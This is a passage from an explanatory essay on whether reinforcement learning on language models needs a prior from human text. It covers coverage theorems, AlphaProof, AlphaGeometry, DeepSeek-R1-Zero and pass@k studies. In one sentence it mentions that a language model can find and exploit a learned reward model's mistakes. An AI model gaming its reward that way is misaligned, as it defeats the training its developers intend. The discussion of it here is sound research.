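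## Does learning from experience need a prior from human text?

Defenders of pretraining think that learning most useful tasks from random weights is a milder version of learning English by typing at random, because early successes are rare. A model pretrained on human text succeeds far more often at first, which gives reward training something to reinforce.

### Thirty steps

Suppose a task takes 30 steps, each with ten options, only one of which is right. The agent gets a reward at the end only if it chose correctly at every step. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in 10³⁰ attempts. At a billion attempts a second, that would take more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. If pretraining has given the agent an 80% chance of choosing correctly at each step, it succeeds with probability 0.8³⁰, or about once in 800 attempts.

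The prior makes the problem much smaller, but the difficulty still grows exponentially with the number of steps, as it did in Montezuma's Revenge. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes the same growth for language models. With 60 steps, the same agent succeeds about once in 650,000 attempts. To succeed once in 800 attempts on a 300-step task, it would have to choose correctly 97.8% of the time.

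Whether a success rate of one in 800 is high enough depends on how many attempts the developer can run. A batch of eight attempts has a 1% chance of containing a success, and a batch of 1,000 has a 71% chance. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only for exactly reproducing the film line about life and a box of chocolates. Qwen2-7B, which initially had about a 3.5% chance of producing the line, made no progress for 40 training steps and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. The researchers also made the line more likely in some models and less likely in others before the reward training. Models that were already likely to produce the line learned it quickly, while models with almost no chance of producing it learned nothing.

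Clay and colleagues also tried a reward that gave partial credit for how close an answer came to the quotation. They report that a detailed and correct reward can teach a model to do something it almost never did before. So a good prior is essential when the reward is pass or fail and comes at the end, but not for reward training in general.

Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, made the broader case for priors in his April 2025 essay "The Second Half". Reinforcement learning needs an algorithm, an environment and a prior, and researchers had focused mostly on the algorithm for decades. Yao thinks the prior turned out to matter most, and that it came from language pretraining, which had nothing to do with reinforcement learning.

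His example is reasoning. A thought doesn't change anything outside the agent, so letting an agent think before it acts is like adding empty boxes to a game in which one box holds a million dollars. A random choice between two boxes is worth $500,000 on average, but adding 98 empty boxes lowers that to $10,000. Thinking helps only if the agent already has some idea which thoughts are useful, and language models get that from text.

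### How much one attempt can teach

Toby Ord makes a related argument about information in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, as much as a fair coin toss. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, the average is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

An agent that nearly always fails learns very little from failing again. For the thirty-step task, the numbers are:

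| Chance of the right option at each step | Success rate | Average information per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (random) | 1 in 10³⁰ | 10⁻²⁸ bits |
| 50% | 1 in a billion | 0.00000003 bits |
| 80% | 1 in 800 | 0.014 bits |
| 90% | 1 in 24 | 0.25 bits |
| 97.7% | 1 in 2 | 1 bit |

Pretraining provides a signal at every token. Ord estimates that each token carries up to 16 bits at the start of pretraining and about 3 bits for most of it. A reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens before it gets one bit of feedback. That is 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than during most of pretraining. An attempt at a long software task can take a million tokens.

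Patel has made much the same calculation. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a reply to both of them, asks why reward training works so well despite this. Reward training can improve a model noticeably in as few as ten steps, which pretraining practically never does. The essay argues that the few bits from reward are all about succeeding at the task, while most of what a model learns by predicting tokens has little to do with the task. As evidence, it notes that training a model to imitate its own successful answers works less well than training it with reward, even though imitation provides a signal on every token.

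Both sides can be right, as the thirty-step task shows. Singling out one sequence from 10³⁰ takes about 100 bits. A model that chooses correctly 80% of the time at each step succeeds about once in 800 attempts, so it lacks only about 10 bits, which its first success provides. Pretraining has in effect supplied the other 90. An agent without a prior needs all 100 and gets an average of 10⁻²⁸ bits per attempt.

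*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* accepts this part of the argument. It says that reward can't teach a language from scratch, and that developers increasingly rely on "mid-training". This is more next-token training, on examples of the kind of work they want, so that the model succeeds often enough for reward training to start.

Ord also writes that these figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn much less from either source. Partial credit can raise the limit for reward. Some of what pretraining teaches has little value, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

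### What the theorems require

Researchers call the probability that a base model gives to good answers its coverage. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure how bad coverage is with the coefficient

$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^\ast(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the pretrained model and $\pi^\ast$ is the best policy under a penalty for moving away from the base model. If we ignore the penalty, $C$ for the thirty-step task is about 800 with the 80% prior and 10³⁰ without the prior.

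They prove that in the worst case a learner has to draw about $C$ answers from the model, or a number that depends on the penalty if that is smaller. In that case, a single hidden answer earns a high reward. The learner can keep drawing answers until the model produces it, or search through an enormous number of possible settings for the policy.

But they also show that poor coverage doesn't have to increase the amount of feedback required. A learner that deliberately looks for informative answers can succeed with a moderate number of reward checks, although finding those answers may take an impractical amount of computation. This would matter in a laboratory where each experiment costs much more than the computing time spent choosing it.

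The proof assumes that the learner can get answers only by sampling from a model and that every policy reweights the base model's answers using a fixed set of features. Real networks also change their features as they learn, so the theorem doesn't directly cover them.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, are more pessimistic about feedback. If the base model gives the right answer with probability $\alpha$, a version of the policy-gradient method can reach an error of $\varepsilon$ with roughly

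$$\frac{1/\alpha + 1/\varepsilon}{\gamma^2}$$

reward checks, where $\gamma$ measures how clearly the right tokens stand out from the wrong ones. If the model does no better than chance on a question, the number of checks can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. The two results differ because Foster and colleagues assume that the reward for one answer says something about the rewards for others. In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's setting, each question has one right answer, and a failure only rules out the answer that failed. They also study simplified language models in which only the last layer learns.

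The exponential growth disappears if the learner gets a reward check after each token. In the thirty-step task, an agent with no prior would then need about ten guesses at each step, or 300 in total.

These results take the base model's coverage as given. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain why pretraining would provide it. They prove that next-token prediction tends to make it rare for a good answer to be at least $N$ times less likely under the model than in the training data, even for long answers. They also prove that this is what a model needs to succeed by producing around $N$ answers and keeping the best. Their main assumption, that the training text already contains good answers to the kind of problem in question, is reasonable for school algebra but much less so for a theorem nobody has proved.

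In Chen and colleagues' experiment on finding paths through graphs, the model's average predictions kept improving while its coverage sometimes got worse. So the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss doesn't guarantee that reward training starts from an equally improved model.

Reward training can also waste a good prior. In an example from *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), a base model gives the best answer a probability of 1/6 and a mediocre answer 1/3, and divides the rest among useless answers. The simplest policy-gradient method mostly reinforces the mediocre answer, because the model produces it more often. The average reward keeps rising, but the best answer becomes so unlikely that the method takes a very long time to find it again.

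None of these theorems requires the coverage to come from human text. An agent that got its 80% from earlier practice would do just as well.

### Getting started without text

Sutton's answer to delayed reward is the value function, but the value function also has to learn what counts as progress. If its estimates in the thirty-step task all start at zero, the temporal-difference error is 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 at every step, and the estimates don't change until the first success. This doesn't matter in Go, because every game has a winner. In Patel's example, a start-up founder who has never sold a company recognises a first paying customer as a good sign, probably because other people have told her it is.

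A rough value function, which scores unfinished answers, may not be enough either. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) proves that even with such a function, the computation needed to find a good answer can grow exponentially with the answer's length unless the scores at successive steps agree closely.

Sutton's other answer, that agents learn from everything they sense, works better in some environments than in others. Suppose the thirty steps are thirty locked doors, each with ten keys to choose from. The agent sees each door open, so if it treats opening a door as a goal, it can find each key separately and finish after about 300 tries. It could set itself such goals with OaK's subproblems or a bonus for novelty. A model answering a maths question sees only the tokens it has just written, which don't show whether it is getting closer to the answer.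 An agent can therefore do without a prior much more easily in a building, or on a computer that returns error messages, than when it is answering maths questions.

Sutton expects developers to copy trained agents, in which case they would pay for learning from nothing only once. He told Patel that copying would be "a huge savings" and much more important than learning from people. It could justify spending a lot on the first agent. But developers can copy pretrained language models just as easily, so copying isn't a reason to prefer either approach, and it doesn't help if the first agent never succeeds.

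In his afterthoughts on the interview, Patel compared human text to fossil fuel, an image borrowed from OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever. Fossil fuel is limited, but an economy couldn't have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels. Patel also argued that imitation and reinforcement learning are closer than Sutton thinks, since next-token prediction resembles reinforcement learning with one-token episodes. The fossil fuel comparison is a good reply to the claim that text is a dead end, but it depends on AI having no other way to get started.

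### Evolution as a prior

Andrej Karpathy, another cofounder of OpenAI, responded to the interview by calling pretraining a crude version of evolution. A newborn zebra can run within an hour or so of birth. If it had to learn by twitching its muscles at random, it would probably die before it learned to run. Evolution has given it most of what it needs. AI developers can't rerun evolution, so they pretrain models on text from the internet instead.

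Karpathy calls language models "ghosts", distilled from what people have written, and thinks they are a different kind of mind from the "animals" that Sutton wants to build. Developers may make the ghosts more like animals over time, or the two may remain as different as planes and birds.

The zebra example is good evidence against starting from nothing, but it doesn't show that the starting point has to be human text. Zebras evolved through natural selection, which is closer to learning from reward than to predicting text because it depends on which animals survive and involves no examples to copy.

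Evolution's prior is also much smaller than the one from human text. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, which can hold at most 6.2 billion bits. At Ord's figure of 3 bits per token, the 36 trillion tokens used to train Qwen3 hold about 17,000 times as much. The genome has no room for that much factual knowledge, so much of what evolution passes on must be ways of learning, along with the basic behaviour an animal needs at birth.

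Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, accepts only part of the comparison. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said he doesn't think pretraining has a human counterpart. He said a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data a language model has and knows much less, but understands it more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make.

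Sutskever thinks evolution may well have given people a strong prior for vision, hearing and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours partly because even a five-year-old sees well enough to recognise cars. But people are also good at learning mathematics and programming, which hardly existed until recently. He infers that people have a better way of learning, not just a better prior. This seems plausible, although mathematics may draw on older abilities that evolution shaped, such as planning and spatial reasoning.

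He also expects value functions to make reinforcement learning more efficient, but says that anything they achieve can be achieved without them, only more slowly. He thinks the deeper problem is that models generalise much worse than people. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, similarly doubts that models have become much better at learning from little data, and thinks developers have mostly given them broader and better data. If so, text provides a prior about what to do in many situations, but not the human ability to learn something new from a few examples.

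### Squirrels and seal hunters

When Patel said that children begin by imitating, Sutton replied that infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone showing them how. He thinks animals learn by prediction and by trial and error, and that imitation is not one of their basic learning processes. He said that squirrels don't go to school and that anyone who understood a squirrel would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence.

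He explained in the Sequoia Capital podcast that a teacher can tell a child that the capital of France is Paris, but not which muscles to move to say "Paris". Javed added that if he copied Sutton's mouth movements exactly, a different sound would come out.

This shows that people can copy results even though they can't copy muscle commands. A child who hears "Paris" can try sounds until one matches. Young songbirds similarly memorise an adult's song, then practise for weeks, finding the right movements by trial and error, until their own song resembles it. Squirrels also learn from one another. In a 1980 experiment by Peter Weigl and Elinor Hanson, red squirrels that had watched an experienced squirrel open hickory nuts became more efficient at it than squirrels that had not.

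The muscle problem also hardly applies to chatbots, because a language model's actions are tokens, and text records exactly which tokens a person chose. It is much more serious for a robot whose body differs from a human one.

Patel's best counterexample comes from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting seals in the Arctic involves many steps, from finding the seal to preparing the meat safely, and no one could work them all out alone. People have to copy their elders, perhaps with small changes, and the knowledge accumulates over generations.

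Another of Henrich's examples is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. People in the Amazon scrape, grate, wash and boil it over several days. A cook who skipped most of these steps could still remove the bitter taste and feel fine, because slow poisoning can take years to show. Someone who relied on their own experience would probably conclude the extra work was pointless. This is the thirty-step problem with a reward that arrives years late, and people solve it by copying a procedure they don't fully understand.

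Sutton told Patel that he agrees with Henrich's account but considers culture "a small thing on top of" trial and error and prediction. He may be right that the part we share with animals is harder to build, since chess has long been easier for computers than walking. But a learner may still need culture, even if culture is easier to build. On the Sequoia Capital podcast, Alfred Lin pointed out that the human brain has barely changed in 10,000 years, and that people now get 10,000 years of knowledge by going to school.

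Javed agreed, and said that an agent's experience should include exposure to human culture. That makes it hard to argue that AI can do without human data, at least if it is supposed to know what people know. The remaining disagreement is about when the agent should read and how it should use what it reads. A child spends years looking, grasping and walking before learning to read, whereas a language model starts with text. The child also learns about books as part of the world and doesn't have to imitate them. Neither Patel nor Sutton cites an experiment that compares starting with text to starting with experience.

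### A prior from video

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, wants to pretrain networks to predict video and other sensory data, so that their prior comes from neither text nor reward. LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss this plan in an interview, *Learning Abstractions*.

Predicting words is easier than predicting video, because a model can give a probability to every word in its vocabulary but not to every possible next frame. Much of each frame is also unpredictable. LeCun's method, JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), trains one network to turn its input into an abstract summary and another to predict the next summary. When a ball rolls behind a sofa, the summary should keep the ball's position and speed and drop the pattern of the carpet. The main difficulty is that the networks can learn to give every scene the same summary, which is perfectly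 predictable but contains no information about the scene.

LeCun also wants agents to plan with a world model and to try actions whose results they are unsure of. He compares this to babies of about eight months who keep throwing toys from a high chair and watching them fall. By ten months they have learned about gravity, and a helium balloon fascinates them because it doesn't fall.

A prior from video answers Sutton's objection that text shows only what people would say, because a video shows what happened next. But it isn't learning from experience in the full sense, since somebody else chose where to point the camera and the network can't intervene. Dreamer 4's success in Minecraft suggests that recordings and practice can work together on a small scale. LeCun concedes that learning from video has proved much harder than learning from text. Video also omits most of what people have worked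 out and written down, so an agent with this prior might know how a door opens but would still have to read to learn how to prepare manioc.

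## How much of AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry came from human data?

Both sides cite two mathematics systems from Google DeepMind. AlphaProof, which proves theorems in subjects such as algebra and number theory, learned mostly by reinforcement learning. AlphaGeometry, which proves theorems about triangles and circles, learned from examples that a program generated. Experience-first researchers present AlphaProof as an agent that moved beyond its human data, while defenders of pretraining can reply that it started as a language model. Both descriptions are accurate, but they omit most of the training stages between those two points.

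### Lean as a source of reward

AlphaProof works in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a mathematical proof. The user states a theorem and then enters tactics, commands that each change what remains to be proved. Lean rejects invalid tactics and lists the remaining goals after each valid one. The proof is complete when none are left.

*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes an open prover modelled on AlphaProof. In one exercise, the prover showed that x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i) using 30 tactics, which a clean-up program cut to three. The first moves everything to one side, the second multiplies out and simplifies, and the third finishes the arithmetic. People wrote the procedures behind these tactics, so the prover has to learn when to use them but doesn't have to learn how to do the algebra.

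In reinforcement learning terms, the open goals are the state and a tactic is an action. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes AlphaProof's reward as 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise. NanoProof, which follows the method that Hubert, Mehta and colleagues published in Nature in 2025, subtracts a point for each level of the proof, so shorter proofs score higher. If a tactic splits a goal into two cases, and one needs three more tactics and the other five, the reward is −6, because only the split and the longer branch count.

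Lean is an unusually trustworthy source of reward, but the software around it can still accept false proofs. NanoProof's prover found 12 that passed because an interface to Lean skipped part of the check. Lean itself rejects them, and Kripner and Straka now confirm every finished proof with Lean directly.

### AlphaProof's training

AlphaProof's prover is a neural network with about 3 billion parameters. According to the Nature paper, it first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text. It then learned to imitate about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics that volunteers have written in Lean.

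AlphaProof also needed enough theorems to practise on, but people had written few suitable problems in Lean. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how DeepMind fine-tuned its language model Gemini to translate about a million problems, ranging from middle-school exercises to Olympiad questions, from ordinary language into Lean. This produced 80 million formal statements, according to Nature Asia's press release, or about 80 for each original problem. A bad translation can still be useful, because AlphaProof tries both to prove and to disprove each statement.

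In the main reinforcement-learning stage, AlphaProof searched for proofs with a version of AlphaZero's method. The network suggested tactics and estimated how much of the proof was left, and the search extended the most promising branches. Each proof it found became training data for the network. A program called the matchmaker chose the problems. NanoProof's version of the matchmaker gives less time to theorems that the prover always or never proves, so the prover practices mostly on those it proves only some of the time.

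Some problems were still too hard. For these, DeepMind used test-time reinforcement learning, in which a language model writes a large number of variants of one problem and AlphaProof trains on those instead of the general collection. The hardest problem at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) concerned functions on the rational numbers such that, for every x and y, at least one of these equations holds:

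$$f(x+f(y)) = f(x)+y \qquad \text{or} \qquad f(f(x)+y) = x+f(y)$$

Contestants had to find the largest number of different values that f(r) + f(−r) can take, which is 2. An easier variant, made up here as an illustration, would require the first equation to hold every time. Then f(r) + f(−r) is always 0, and the proof takes a few lines. Practice on variants like this could teach the prover techniques that also help with the original problem.

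Kripner and Straka collected the computing costs, measured in TPU-days (one of Google's AI chips running for a day):

| Stage | Training material | TPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | About 1 million human problems, turned into 80 million statements | 100,000 |
| Main reinforcement learning | Proofs and disproofs that AlphaProof found | 80,000 |
| Test-time reinforcement learning | Variants of one hard problem | Up to 500 per problem |

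They also list 10 TPU-days for base training, which looks too low to include the pretraining, because one pass over 300 billion tokens would take the chip they assume about two months at full speed. But even a few thousand TPU-days would be a small part of the total. Surprisingly, translating human problems took more computation than learning to solve them.

In the Nature paper, AlphaProof solved about 33% of past IMO problems outside geometry with two TPU-minutes of search per problem, and 44% with 12 TPU-hours. The last stage, test-time reinforcement learning, raised this to 58% with 500 TPU-days. This was a large gain on problems that the longer search had failed to solve, but it took a thousand times as much computation.

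DeepMind doesn't seem to have published a version of AlphaProof that started from random weights, which would be the most useful comparison for this dispute. Kripner and Straka consider supervised training necessary because just writing valid and varied tactics is hard, but they didn't test a prover without it. They describe their prover, NanoProof, as trained from scratch, meaning that it didn't start from somebody else's language model. It still learned from 10 billion tokens of mathematical text and code, 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib and about 97,000 translated problems. With roughly 1/63,000 of AlphaProof's total computation, it solved 50.8% of MiniF2F, a standard set of school and competition problems, within 16 attempts at each.

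### A hundred thousand proofs, then a hundred million

Silver and Sutton's figure of 100,000 human proofs is about right. Kripner and Straka extracted 92,927 proofs from a recent version of Mathlib after dropping the 9.5% they couldn't convert, which implies a total of about 103,000. The 300,000 steps that AlphaProof imitated are single tactics from proofs like these.

Their figure of 100 million generated proofs is harder to match to a published number. The closest is the 80 million translated statements, but those are problems rather than proofs, and they were translated from a million problems written by people. AlphaProof may well have found 100 million proofs in total, since it could return to the same statement many times.

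Experience may have supplied nearly all the proofs, but almost every problem was derived from a human one. Silver and Sutton's figures also leave out the 300 billion tokens of pretraining. AlphaProof is good evidence that experience can become the main source of training data, but not that an agent can learn without human data.

### Four problems out of six

AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 out of 42 points at the 2024 IMO, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). They were one point short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 contestants won. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including a problem about functions that only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Neither solved either of the two combinatorics problems.

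Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others, because AlphaProof was still training on variants during the contest. People translated the problems into formal language by hand, and a separate team at DeepMind built language-model systems to work out final answers. Those systems matter for questions such as "how many values can it take?", because Lean can check a proof that the answer is 2 only after a person or system has proposed 2.

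### AlphaGeometry's generated theorems

AlphaGeometry used no human proofs or problems in training. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes how it combines a symbolic deduction engine with a small language model.

The engine starts from the facts given in a problem and derives everything it can. One part applies geometric rules of the form "if these statements are true, so is this one". The other does algebra on angles, ratios and distances. For example, if b and d are both halfway between a and c, it concludes that b = d. The two parts take turns until neither finds anything new, usually within seconds or minutes.

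The engine can't add a point to the diagram, and many hard proofs need one. Suppose a triangle ABC has AB = AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine runs out of deductions without finding a proof. The language model then adds D, the midpoint of BC, and the engine runs again. Triangles ABD and ACD have equal sides, because AB = AC, BD = DC and they share AD, so their angles are also equal. Because D lies on BC, their angles at B and C are also those of the large triangle, which completes the proof.

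To teach the model to suggest such points, the researchers sampled almost a billion random sets of starting facts and ran the engine on them. For each conclusion, a program traced which facts the proof had used. A random diagram might include the triangle and the midpoint D, and the engine might find that the angles are equal. The proof uses D, but the theorem can be stated without it. The program therefore removes D from the problem and adds "construct D" to the proof, which gives the model an example of a useful construction.

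In three days on 100,000 processors, this process produced 100 million different theorems with proofs, 9 million of which needed an added point. The 151-million-parameter language model started from random weights and learned to predict the tokens of these proofs. It trained first on all of them and then only on those with added points.

On 30 IMO problems from 2000 onwards, Trinh and colleagues compared these methods:

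| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Geometric rules only | 7 |
| Full engine (rules and algebra) | 14 |
| Full engine, with GPT-4 suggesting points | 15 |
| Full engine, with hand-written rules for adding points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry trained only on proofs with added points | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry trained on a fifth of the data | 21 |

AlphaGeometry's model was trained on no human mathematics. GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of it, but its suggestions helped the engine solve only one problem that it couldn't solve alone. At least for this narrow skill, the right generated data was much more useful than general human text.

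### How much did the learning add?

Later work suggests that other methods can solve many of the 11 problems, out of 25 solved, that the table seems to attribute to the language model. Wu's method, a technique from the 1970s, turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations in the coordinates of its points. Trinh and colleagues reported that it solved ten of the problems. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) found that it solves 15. Combined with the engine's rules and algebra, it solves 21 without any learning, on a laptop and within five minutes per problem. Adding Wu's method to AlphaGeometry raised its score to 27.

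In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025), a simpler program that added points at random matched AlphaGeometry by solving 25 of the 30 problems, and one with hand-written rules for choosing points solved 28. A learned sense of where to add points is less useful if the deduction engine is fast enough to test many random ones. Learning can still help with the hardest problems. TongGeometry, the system in *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024), solved all 30, and its learned value model was crucial for the two most difficult. However, its designers used 196 human Olympiad problems to guide its search.

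AlphaGeometry 2 improved almost every part of the original. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Le and Luong, 2025) reports that it solved 84% of IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 54% for the original. People had extended the formal language to cover 88% of those problems, up from 66%. The engine was about a hundred times faster, and the model trained on about ten times as much generated data. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the 2024 geometry problem in 19 seconds. It proposed a point E on a certain line so that angle AEB was a right angle. The midpoint of AB is then equally far from A, B and E, which produced the similar triangles the proof needed.

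Chervonyi and colleagues also tested whether pretraining on human text helps. They trained two models of the same size on generated geometry proofs, one from random weights and the other after pretraining on mathematical text. The pretrained model began with a lower loss, but after about 200 billion tokens the two losses were the same. So human text gave an early advantage that disappeared, and it did no visible harm. This result may not hold in fields where nobody can generate millions of correct proofs.

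### Is generated data experience?

To produce AlphaGeometry's training data, a fixed program sampled diagrams and the engine worked out what followed from them. The language model then learned from the results by ordinary next-token prediction. The data did not come from experience as defined here, because the model didn't act while the researchers were collecting it. The finished system's weights also don't change when it fails to prove something.

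Silver and Sutton also expect an improving agent to outgrow this kind of data. AlphaGeometry's results partly fit that expectation, since five times as much data raised its score only from 21 to 25. AlphaGeometry 2 had more data, but its designers also had to improve the generator. AlphaProof does learn from experience, because it chooses tactics, observes the results in Lean, and gets different training data as it improves.

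Generated data does share one advantage with experience, in that each conclusion follows from the starting facts, whatever people believe about it. The generator even rediscovered some known theorems, although Trinh and colleagues attribute this partly to the building steps they gave it, such as taking the centroid of a triangle. Those steps reflect centuries of human judgement about which points are interesting.

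### Olympiad gold in ordinary prose

In April 2025, Silver and Sutton wrote that AlphaProof had eclipsed human-centred approaches to mathematics. Three months later, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points at that year's IMO, enough for gold. They read the problems in English, wrote their proofs in ordinary prose, and kept to the contest's time limits. In July 2026, a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first to achieve a perfect score (Chen, 2026, *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*).

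These models rely on human text at least as much as AlphaProof did, so the system that relies less on it no longer does better at the Olympiad. But they also used a lot of reinforcement learning, and the problems change every year, so the scores don't isolate the effect of human text or reinforcement learning. Somebody has to grade a proof written in prose, whereas Lean can check a formal proof automatically.

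Language models have also done well in Lean itself. Kripner and Straka report that Goedel-Prover-V2 solves 88.1% of MiniF2F within 32 attempts and that Seed-Prover solves 99.6%. Both systems build on large language models. It is still an open question whether a small network with a good search could do as well with the same total computation, because reports on such provers usually leave out the computation used to pretrain the underlying model.

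### Who supplied what

| | AlphaProof | AlphaGeometry |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | About 300 billion tokens | None |
| Human proofs | About 100,000 | None |
| Practice problems | Translated from about 1 million human ones | Generated at random |
| Built by people | Lean, Mathlib's definitions and tactics, the training method | The geometry language, deduction rules, building steps and generator |
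| Supplied by the system | Proofs, disproofs and variants of hard problems | Theorems, proofs and suggestions for new points |

AlphaGeometry avoided human data by relying more on hand-built knowledge of geometry, which goes against the bitter lesson. Trinh and colleagues say that to apply the method to another field, people would need to write definitions for that field, a way to sample starting facts, a deduction engine, and a procedure for tracing each conclusion back to the facts it depends on. They expect this to be difficult in combinatorics, where formal definitions are still at an early stage.

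AlphaProof doesn't need a new engine for each branch of mathematics, because Lean can express all of them. It does need people to supply a great many problems and enough examples to learn how Lean proofs are written. It could produce far more proofs than people had, but people had already chosen most of the problems.

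## Can reinforcement learning take a text-trained model beyond human knowledge?

Olympiad problems have known solutions, so a language model can get a perfect score without going beyond what people know. Silver and Sutton wrote in 2025 that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities but probably can't, by itself, produce superhuman intelligence in many important fields. Their claim doesn't settle what reward training can add. To investigate that, researchers can compare the same model before and after reward training, or look for discoveries that nobody had made before.

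A model trained only to imitate people can sometimes outperform them. In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a network to predict the moves of chess players rated no higher than 1,000. It played at about 1,500 when it nearly always chose its most probable move. This works because different players make different mistakes. If 60% of players find the right move and the rest split among four bad ones, the most probable move is the right one. But a network trained on players rated up to 1,500 didn't surpass them, and choosing the most probable move can't find one that hardly any player would consider.

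### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that had learned to reason from rewards, with no worked examples after pretraining. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The name recalls AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights.

DeepSeek used a verifiable reward, based on automatic checks of programs and of final answers in maths. The model also got credit for putting its reasoning and its answer between the right markers. DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model because a language model can find and exploit the reward model's mistakes. The reward didn't depend on the reasoning itself, so the model could use whatever reasoning led to correct answers.

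The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and an algorithm called GRPO gave answer $i$ the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation come from the same 16 answers. Leaving out the credit for format, if four answers are right, each gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. If only one is right, its weight is 3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect. If none are right, the model learns nothing from the question.

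On the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school mathematicians, R1-Zero's success rate on single attempts rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised it to 86.7%. The model also began to write much longer answers, often rechecking earlier steps. Zichen Liu and colleagues, in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), found that DeepSeek-V3-Base sometimes rechecked its steps before any reward training. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek gave its next model, R1, a few thousand readable examples to imitate first.

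### Many attempts at the same problem

A score like R1-Zero's can rise because the model solves problems it could never solve before, or because it solves more reliably the ones it already got right now and then. Researchers try to separate these with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

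A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@256, the chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, of 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. If reinforcement learning makes the model succeed every time, its pass@1 rises by 99 percentage points but its pass@256 rises by only about eight.

Reward training can also lower pass@k. Here is a made-up case with two problems:

| | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
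|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| After reward training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Sixteen attempts at problem B all fail about 85% of the time. Most of the reward therefore goes to habits that work on problem A, and these can crowd out the habits B needs.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with reward-trained versions on maths, programming and questions about images. Most were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The reward-trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. With 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23. Its reward-trained version solved 19, all of which the base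 model also solved.

Yue and colleagues concluded that current reward training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. They found that a model did gain new abilities when it imitated a stronger model's reasoning.

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, which makes results at large $k$ hard to interpret. 1,024 random guesses at a problem would include the right answer 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read solutions to some of the hardest problems, and found sound reasoning behind most of the successes. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success only if another model also judged its reasoning correct. By that measure, a reward-trained version of Qwen2.5-32B stayed ahead of its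 base model on AIME problems even at large $k$. But guessing can't explain the programming results, because a random program almost never passes its tests.

### Longer training and harder problems

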